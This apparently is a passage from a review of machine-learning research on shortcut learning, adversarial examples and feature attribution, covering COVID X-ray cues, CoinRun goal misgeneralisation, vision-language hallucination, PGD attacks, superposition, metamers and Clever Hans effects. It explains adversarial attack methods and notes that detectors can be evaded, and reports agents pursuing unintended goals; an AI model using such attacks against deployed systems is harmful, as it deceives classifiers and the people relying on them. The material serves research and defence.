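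Feature attribution highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which. DeGrave and colleagues tested their effect by swapping the markers between an X-ray of a COVID-19 patient and one of another patient. The network's log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first X-ray and rose by 13.85 for the second, an increase in the odds by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. This test used a single pair of X-rays. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the log odds by 6.57.

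A radiologist would find nothing odd about an X-ray with a different style of letter, but that letter could reverse the network's diagnosis. Testing at a new hospital might not expose the network's reliance on such a cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from other hospitals. If COVID-19 patients at both hospitals are more often men than other patients are, for example, a network that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy for the wrong reason.

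### When the shortcut is a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward. Like a label, the reward does not specify which aspect of a success mattered. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed the consequences in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

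In training, the agent received the same reward whether its goal was to "get the coin", "go to the wall" or "move right". To distinguish the last two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. Its behaviour therefore fits "move right" best, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases like this, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

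The score can hide the problem because the coin is often in the agent's way, so the agent can get it without looking for it. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%.

The training levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but variety helped only when it separated the coin from the end of the level. In the original experiment, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent whose training coins were spread over the last fifth of the level, which was enough for it to find coins anywhere. A person might think new layouts add much more variety than moving the coin a short way to the left.

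### Shortcuts in language and vision-language models

Recent general-purpose models also rely on context. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 questions about whether an object was present in a photograph. In each question, the object was either present and suited to the scene or absent and unsuited to it. They then changed the object but kept the photograph and the correct answer. For a baseball field, they replaced "Is there a baseball bat?" with a question about a vehicle, which was also in the photograph. For a rural scene with a cow, they replaced a question about a truck with one about a sheep, neither of which was in the photograph.

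GPT-5 scored 100 on the original questions and 61 on the new ones, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. Three smaller models dropped from 96–98 to about 58. In other examples, GPT-5 missed a train in an office and reported a ball on a baseball field that had none. Madras and Zemel had found the same two errors in much simpler classifiers. On a larger set of 2,000 questions, the best of 18 models scored 79.6.

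Context may not explain the whole drop on the paired questions. Li and colleagues attribute all of it to context because the photographs were the same, but a vehicle in the distance may also be smaller or harder to see than a bat in someone's hands. The invented objects are stronger evidence for the effect of context, because size and visibility can't explain why a model reports an object that isn't there. In *What's in Common?*, Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models invented more objects when a scene contained similar ones, and they suspect that the models rely on which objects appeared together in training.

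In text, the cue can be a familiar symbol. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a study of arithmetic in which language models fell back on the usual associations of symbols when a new system gave those symbols different meanings. Training a model to reason step by step seems to reduce its sensitivity to superficial cues without removing it. In *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025), simple cues lowered accuracy on the most affected dataset by an average of 14% for ordinary language models and 10% for reasoning models.

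Shortcuts can also determine when an agent acts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on factual questions, for which a web search is useful, and on mathematics problems. Some of the factual questions carried a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number. When the same tag later appeared on mathematics problems, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on one set of problems and 19.9 on another. The reverse experiment, which added code-related tags to the mathematics problems, had little effect. This may be because a cue gains influence when it appears on tasks the agent is getting better at, and the agents improved steadily at the factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics.

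### Do scale and diverse data remove shortcuts?

The example of cows and camels suggests why scale might help. A collection of billions of photographs includes many cows on beaches and roads, which weakens the link between cow and grass, and a larger network may recognize shapes more reliably. CLIP, whose original version was trained on 400 million captioned images, fits this account because it came close to people in every column of Burgert and colleagues' comparison. The captions may have helped as well as the scale. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of vision networks made them rely less on misleading backgrounds and hair colour.

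Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that larger datasets would not be enough to prevent shortcut learning, because many shortcuts reflect real patterns in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so collecting more photographs in the same way preserves that pattern.

The largest test so far supports parts of both arguments. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared 194 CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). In one test, the models identified the hair colour of celebrities, among whom blonde hair was associated with being a woman. In the other, they classified cars as urban or country types, with the background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, as misleading cues. On these tests, the researchers scored each model by its accuracy on the group where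 it did worst, for example country cars in a city beside a traffic light. The table shows how closely the models' rankings by size and by amount of training data matched their rankings by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | ImageNet accuracy | One misleading cue | Two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

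Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. On tests with two misleading cues, it was better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, and averaged 4.2 points worse. ImageNet accuracy also did not reliably predict performance with misleading cues. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet ranged from 31% to 86% on the worst group of cars.

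More data helped, and how it was selected also seemed to matter. Models trained on one curated collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group of cars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the two sets of models also differed in other ways. The car images are artificial composites, and the study covers none of the large chat models. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in multimodal language models, where scale improved results modestly and training on several images at once improved them more.

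The evidence therefore favours breaking a particular link in the data over making the data larger or more varied in general. This works best when somebody can name the link. Madras and Zemel tried a method that groups pictures by the object and its most typical surroundings, then concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. The average AUROC on the hard pictures rose from 0.865 to 0.911. When they defined "hard" by the gist of the whole scene, which those groups capture less well, it rose only from 0.826 to 0.849. The method raised the probability of "cow" from 0.6% to about 50% for the cows on pavement, but lowered it from 74% to about 25% for the cows on grass behind the giraffe.

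Routine data cleaning is unlikely to find links that nobody has identified. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that the examples that teach a shortcut usually have correct labels, so a filter that looks for labelling mistakes will keep them. For example, it would keep a photograph of a cow on grass labelled "cow".

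## What do adversarial examples show about the disagreement?

The shortcuts in cow photographs and hospital X-rays arose by accident, but people search for adversarial examples deliberately. They use the model's own numbers to guide the search, so they can find disagreements that no tester would think to look for.

People and models can disagree in two opposite ways. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's answer for an image *x*, *o*(*x*) people's answer, and *D*(*x*, *x′*) the distance between *x* and a changed version, *x′*. Let ε be a small limit and *L* a large one.

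| | Size of the change | Model's answer | People's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small change** | *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε | *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) | *o*(*x′*) = *o*(*x*) |
| **Large change** | *D*(*x*, *x′*) > *L* | *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) | *o*(*x′*) ≠ *o*(*x*) |

After the small change, people still see an ordinary dog, but the model answers "cat". After the large change, people see coloured noise, but the model still answers "dog".

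### How a small change alters the answer

An attacker leaves the network's own numbers alone and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss, which training reduces. A standard method, projected gradient descent, repeats this update:

*x′* ← Π[*x′* + α · sign(∇ loss(*x′*, *y*))]

Here *y* is the correct label. The gradient, ∇ loss, shows whether raising each pixel value slightly would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss, and Π returns any value that is more than ε from its original to within that limit.

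Such tiny steps work because their effects add up across many values. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose a network's score for "cat" were a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001. Moving each value by 2 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, always in the direction that raises the score, adds 196,608 × 2 × 0.001 ≈ 393. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only 2 × 0.001 × √196,608 ≈ 0.9. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed early on that they behave roughly like one for small changes to the input. That would explain why a network can withstand random noise but fail on a carefully chosen change of the same size.

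### Robust and non-robust features

The arithmetic leaves open why a network would give weight to patterns that people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function *g* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average:

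E[*y* · *g*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst permitted change, δ, to each image:

E[min over δ of *y* · *g*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose two features both average 0.5 on the first measure. If an attacker can lower one of them by 0.1, it still averages 0.4 and is robust. If the attacker can lower the other by 0.8, it averages −0.3 and points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it doesn't account for attackers.

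To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

1. Take a photograph from the original training set, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat".
3. Store the changed photograph under the label "cat". To a person, it is a mislabelled dog.
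4. Repeat this for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on unchanged photographs with their correct labels.

The new labels were either random or set by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a "cat". The table shows the new classifiers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
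|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule gives stronger evidence, although its figures are lower. Gabriel Goh showed in a reply to the paper that with random labels, a faint trace of the visible content can still help a little. Under the fixed rule, visible content is misleading, so a learner that relied on it would call every dog in the test a cat and score about zero. The classifier that scored 43.7% must have learned from something else in the pictures that also occurs in ordinary photographs.

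This account also explains why an adversarial example built for one network often fools others. Networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same faint patterns. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures.

On this view, the changed image of a dog contains real evidence for "cat" that people do not use. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon, since people decide which changes should make no difference.

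### Are these real features?

Some adversarial examples look like plain errors. Preetum Nakkiran constructed a set that fooled one network but not others, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist and claim only that non-robust features are enough to make a model vulnerable.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised the broader possibility that a feature might help a classifier trained on labels but be of little use for anything else. They made versions of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust or only non-robust features, and trained networks on them in four ways: from labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier could identify the objects from what each network had learned,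 and divided this by the result for the original pictures. The lowest of the four scores was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones.

Both kinds of feature came from classifiers trained on labels, so training on labels cannot by itself explain why only the robust ones carried over. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features resemble shortcuts tied to one way of training. This narrows the 2019 claim but does not overturn it. The patterns do predict labels in ordinary photographs, as a grassy background predicts cows, but they seem to hold little of the information that other kinds of learning need.

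Adversarial examples may also arise without any special pattern in the data. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues that replaced images with points on two nested spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. The points had no texture or background, and only their distance from the centre distinguished the two classes. A network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million new ones. Its boundary between the spheres was still wrong along most of its axes, so it would assign some points on each sphere to the other.

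*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) also attributes adversarial examples to geometry. It compares the set of images that a network places in a category with the set that people would place there, and reports that the network's set has far more dimensions. If so, removing adversarial examples would require networks whose categories have as few dimensions as people's.

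### Interference between features

Work from 2025 looks for the cause in how networks store features. An ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 categories using a list of only 512 activations. Each category corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions, so some must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off feature *j*, it also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it:

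reading of *j* = *aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (**v***ᵢ* · **v***ⱼ*)

Here *a* is the strength of a feature, **v** is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary photograph might activate three of them at strength 1, which adds a harmless 0.15 to the "cat" reading. An attacker who raises all 100 by 0.2 adds 1.0, as much as a real cat would.

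Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks where they could measure how features overlapped. They calculated the best attack from the overlaps alone, then ran projected gradient descent. The two attacks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random changes. The share of attacks that worked on two different networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. Similar feature arrangements could therefore also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

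In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) varied the amount of superposition in networks that had to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give the correct answers for attacked inputs, reduced the superposition. For ResNet-18 they had only indirect evidence, because they could not set the amount of superposition in a realistic network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features, reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Near the network's output, attacked photographs activated about 351 of these features on average, compared with 126 for clean ones.

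The evidence supports superposition as one cause but does not show that it is the main one. Stevinson and colleagues call it sufficient but not necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a formula for the attack does not by itself show what causes the vulnerability.

The explanations differ over whether the model has detected a real pattern. If non-robust features are responsible, the altered dog image contains a real statistical trace of cats that people miss. If interference is responsible, the image contains traces of many things unrelated to cats, and these raise the reading for "cat" as a side effect. The relabelling experiment cannot decide between the explanations, since Gorton and Lewis argue that interfering combinations of useful features could also teach a new classifier. The difference matters for research on what a model treats as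 familiar, because a model that detects a real pattern is applying a different standard from people, while a model affected by interference is making an error even by its own standard.

### Large changes that leave the answer intact

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) took the opposite approach in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, starting with images that showed no object. They generated "fooling images" in two ways. Gradient ascent adjusts the pixels to raise the network's confidence in a chosen label. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly alters pictures and keeps the versions that the network labels more confidently. Some of the results looked like television static, yet networks labelled them as lions and other familiar things with 99.99% confidence.

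*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) starts from a real photograph instead. The procedure adjusts the pixels to keep the loss on the correct label low, and moves the picture away from the original whenever the distance between them falls below a minimum, *L*. Earlier work had shown that such pictures are easy to make but had only assumed that people would not recognise them.

Borji used CIFAR-10 photographs and a ResNet-18 that classified all of them correctly. He mainly compared this network with a second one, VGG-11, as a stand-in for people, and also ran a pilot with five people. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each named correctly, along with results for random noise of the same size as the adversarial change. At a distance of 16, the change is about as large as the content of the picture.

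| Distance from the original | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked network (ResNet-18) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stand-in network (VGG-11) | 93 | 96.5 | 80 | 64 | 48.5 |
| Five people | 85 | 88 | 63 | 37 | 8 |
| Stand-in network, random noise | 93 | 54 | 20 | 15 | 14.5 |
| Five people, random noise | 85 | 81 | 50 | 44 | 5 |

The fall to about 49% therefore measures how well one network classifies pictures optimised for another, not how well people recognise them. The pilot suggests that people do much worse than the stand-in, but it had only 260 judgements, and the 8% is one correct answer out of twelve. In most of the other cases at that distance, people chose "cannot tell".

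Random noise of the same size hurt the stand-in network more than the attack did, so the attack seems to preserve some content that another network can use. For the five people, the effects of the two kinds of change were too close to distinguish. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet categories, a second network still correctly labeled only 10% of the attacked pictures at a moderate distance and almost none at greater distances, so the information that preserves the attacked network's answer on these photographs is mostly specific to that network.

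Borji also tested whether OOD detectors would flag the pictures, using thresholds that wrongly flag 5% of clean pictures. Two scores that use only the network's outputs (its highest class probability and a related quantity called energy) flagged none. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations lie from those of training images, flagged all of them. The model therefore processed the pictures in an unusual way, but its confidence did not reflect this.

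However, that detector does not measure what people find odd. It flagged every picture even at a distance of 1, where people still named 88% correctly. With a small vision transformer in place of ResNet-18, it flagged only 43% to 50% of the pictures. An attacker who knows that such a detector is in use can also evade it.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

A network can give two images the same label even when their activations are very different, so keeping the same answer is a loose requirement. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) set a stricter one in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network. To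 make one, the researchers recorded the activations for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until its activations matched. Every later stage then matches too, including the final answer.

People sorted the metamers of ten vision networks into sixteen categories. They recognised those from early stages, which still resemble the photograph, but were close to guessing for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Vision networks trained without labels also gave this result, as did those trained on repainted photographs to reduce their texture bias, so neither labels nor texture can be the whole explanation.

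A late-stage metamer is harder to detect than Borji's pictures. People would call it noise, but its activations at the late stage nearly match those of an ordinary photograph. A detector that reads only that stage or later ones has almost no information to tell the two apart, because the network has already discarded the difference. An earlier stage may still reveal it.

Most of these equivalences are specific to one network. Feather and colleagues found that when people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) built images that matched a photograph's activations in several networks at once. Images from groups of convolutional networks could look natural and recognisable, presumably because matching several networks limited the effect of each one's quirks, but images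 from groups of standard transformers did not.

### Do people respond to the same changes?

Researchers often describe adversarial images as meaningless to people, but few had asked people about them before Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 fooling images made by Nguyen and colleagues. For each image, people saw the label a machine had chosen and a label taken at random from the other images, and guessed which was the machine's. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random. In another experiment, participants chose among all 48 labels, and Zhou and Firestone report that 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

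That last figure is the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance, not the share of answers that matched. Guessing among 48 labels gives one match in 48 images on average, so anyone with two matches counted as above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated that even blindfolded participants would reach 45% by this method. They reanalysed the data and found that the average person had matched the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing. The agreement came largely from a minority of images, including one that looked like a chain-link fence.

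Dujmović and colleagues also ran the experiment with harder alternatives. One fooling image, which a network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve. When the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", the curve was no longer enough to identify the network's label. Across ten images of this kind, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random and 25% expected from guessing. The network chose its label from a thousand options with more than 99% confidence. People can evidently often see which colours or shapes a network might have responded to, but those cues rarely identify its label.

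Small changes to a picture need a subtler test, because a dog still looks like a dog afterwards. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two versions of the same picture. In one experiment, with 389 people, they changed one version to make networks more likely to answer "cat", for example, and the other to make them more likely to answer "truck". The original picture showed something else, such as an omelette. People could look for as long as they liked and had to choose the more cat-like version or, in other rounds, the more truck-like one. General distortion cannot explain a consistent preference for the matching version, because the right choice from the same pair depends on the question.

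People leaned slightly the same way as the networks. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels, they chose the same version as the networks 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. People's bias grew with larger changes and appeared in every pair of categories tested.

This small effect suggests that the changes don't exploit only accidents inside a network, since people would then have no reason to lean in the same direction. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that both people and networks are sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images, which fits the idea of non-robust features. But they made their changes against several networks at once, which favours patterns the networks share over the quirks of any one. The result therefore shows that people also pick up a signal in some adversarial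 changes, but not necessarily in most.

### Does training against attacks bring models closer to people?

If people share a little of the networks' sensitivity, adversarial training might increase the overlap by making networks ignore changes that people ignore. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo attacked networks that had undergone adversarial training. They allowed changes of up to 30 on a scale where two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130. The changes that altered these networks' answers also altered people's, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The essay presents this as a clue that better training may eventually remove adversarial examples.

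Other evidence suggests that adversarial training brings networks only partly into line with people. Feather and colleagues found that it made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late network stages remained harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, those that best resisted attacks did not have reliably more recognisable metamers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), as its title indicates, also concludes that a network can resist attacks without categorising images as people do. In Borji's experiments, adversarial training gave a network 45% accuracy under small-change attacks, but the network still kept its original answer for every picture that the large-change attack had altered beyond recognition.

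Training against small changes can worsen the opposite failure, in which the human answer changes but the model's does not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) defines inputs that cause this failure as invariance-based adversarial examples. For instance, a few strokes can turn one handwritten digit into another, and a network trained to keep its answer for everything within a fixed distance of the original image may keep it for the new digit. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to such examples than other networks.

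A fixed distance in pixels does not correspond to a fixed difference in meaning, and no calculation on the pixels or the model could have determined whether an altered digit needed a new label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) therefore used human labellers to check its altered digits, and counted a change as successful only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label.

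## Can feature attribution show what a model relies on?

Adversarial examples show that people and models can disagree, but they don't show which parts of an ordinary input a model uses. Researchers try to find that out with feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. For a photograph, the result is usually a heatmap. If the heatmap highlights something people would ignore, such as the small letters on the chest X-rays described earlier, it may have revealed a mismatch.

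### How integrated gradients works

The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel fails to measure that pixel's importance once the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, which would assign *x* no importance, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

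Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, *x′*, which is an input that stands for the absence of anything interesting. It averages the gradient of the model's output, *F*, along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

attribution of *xᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives *x* an attribution of 1. The attributions always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

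With two inputs, the choice of baseline starts to matter. Take *f* = *x₁* × *x₂* at the point (2, 3), where the output is 6, and a baseline of (0, 0):

1. The points on the line are (2α, 3α), with α running from 0 to 1.
2. The gradient with respect to *x₁* is *x₂*, or 3α, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 3.
3. The gradient with respect to *x₂* is *x₁*, or 2α, which averages 1. Multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3.

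If the baseline is (2, 0) instead, *x₁* doesn't change along the line, so its attribution is 0. The gradient with respect to *x₂* is 2 along the whole line, so the attribution of *x₂* is 2 × 3 = 6.

| Baseline | Attribution of *x₁* | Attribution of *x₂* |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero. All three baselines meet that condition, but they differ in which input values count as normal. With (2, 0), a first input of 2 counts as normal, so only the second input can receive any attribution.

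For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as what people would intuitively consider an absence of signal. Black pixels in the input then always get zero attribution. The pure black hands of a clock with a white dial would get none, even if the model reads the time from them. If the baseline is a photograph of the same clock at 10:10, only pixels that differ between the two pictures can get any attribution. Whoever picks the baseline therefore decides what counts as normal, usually by human standards.

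The rule for sharing credit also involves a choice. If a function outputs the smaller of two numbers, then for the input (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley-Shubik method, from economics, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers somewhat subjective, but they argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients.

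### Copyright tags on photographs of horses

The best-known mismatch that attribution has exposed involves a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering twenty kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that statistically summarises small patches of a picture. Both were about equally good at finding horses, scoring 81.6% and 80.5%.

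Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score backwards through the layers to the pixels. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer classified it as a horse, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network.

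Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing their faces.

The neural network had also learned to use a hidden cue, the padding in aeroplane pictures. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled them out by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips of sky. Nobody noticed this cue by looking through heatmaps for all twenty categories. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when they had a program group similar heatmaps across the whole dataset and then examined the groups.

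### Models trained without labels

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) extended this work to models that learn without category labels. Many other systems build on such models, so a single bad cue can spread to all of them.

These models often don't output a category to explain, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained similarity instead. Their method splits the similarity between two pictures into contributions from pairs of regions, one in each picture. CLIP treated two photographs of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. When the researchers added the logo to every picture in a test of eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text restored the accuracy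 to 85.0%. Two models trained only on images, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck itself. But on photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people in the picture and hardly at all to the fish.

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a system built solely to judge what is unusual. It inspects factory products, such as bottles and toothbrushes, by measuring how far a photograph is from its nearest neighbours among photographs of faultless products. The heatmaps mostly highlighted real defects, but some of the score came from very fine detail across the background.

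The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths away such detail. People would probably find the new pictures as good as the old ones or better. The detector's scores fell, and the share of defective products it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring all the pictures slightly before scoring them restored most of the detector's performance. An earlier study of such detectors, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), found that every model it tested relied on the wrong cues in at least some cases.

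### Confident answers from a few pixels

Networks can also answer confidently from scattered pixels that, unlike a copyright tag, mean nothing to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* and called it overinterpretation.

A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the network's confidence in its answer above a threshold when everything else is blank. The search for one repeatedly blanks out the pixel whose removal reduces the confidence least. In one study using CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 1,024 pixels, an average of less than 5% of the pixels was enough for 99% confidence.

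The table shows the accuracy of one network, ResNet20, on three versions of the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

| Pixels shown | Trained on full pictures | Trained on the same kind of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, chosen by the search | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 10.0% | 50.3% |

Four people who tried to name the object from the chosen 5% got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people who see full pictures. Colour probably helped them, since blue often means a ship, an aeroplane or a bird. The networks were on average slightly more confident about the fragments than about the full pictures, even though nothing like the fragments was in their training data.

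Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns, because networks trained only on fragments do well on new fragments. But the search keeps the pixels that support the first network's answer, so the choice of pixels may reveal that answer. The fragments were also specific to one network. A ResNet18 classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 trained separately on the same pictures was only 25.8% accurate on them.

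A fragment can also be enough for an answer without being what the network relies on when given the whole picture, because several different fragments might each be enough. The result is still a reason not to judge heatmaps by whether they look sensible. If a network uses pixels that look meaningless to people, a faithful heatmap will look like nonsense, and a method that produces sensible-looking heatmaps will mislead.

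### Comparing human and model importance maps

Comparing heatmaps with human judgment on a large scale requires data on which parts of a picture people consider important. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses data from ClickMe, an online game in which a player reveals parts of a picture to a neural network partner that tries to name the object as early as possible. The parts that players click most often make up the human importance map. The game covered nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures.

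For each of 84 networks, Fel and colleagues computed a simple gradient heatmap and its rank correlation with the human map. They divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two random halves of the players. The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. People concentrated on animals' faces and on the useful parts of objects, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks used more of the surroundings. About half of the networks matched an individual human map no better than a single average map did. That average map mostly reflects people's habit of clicking near the centre.

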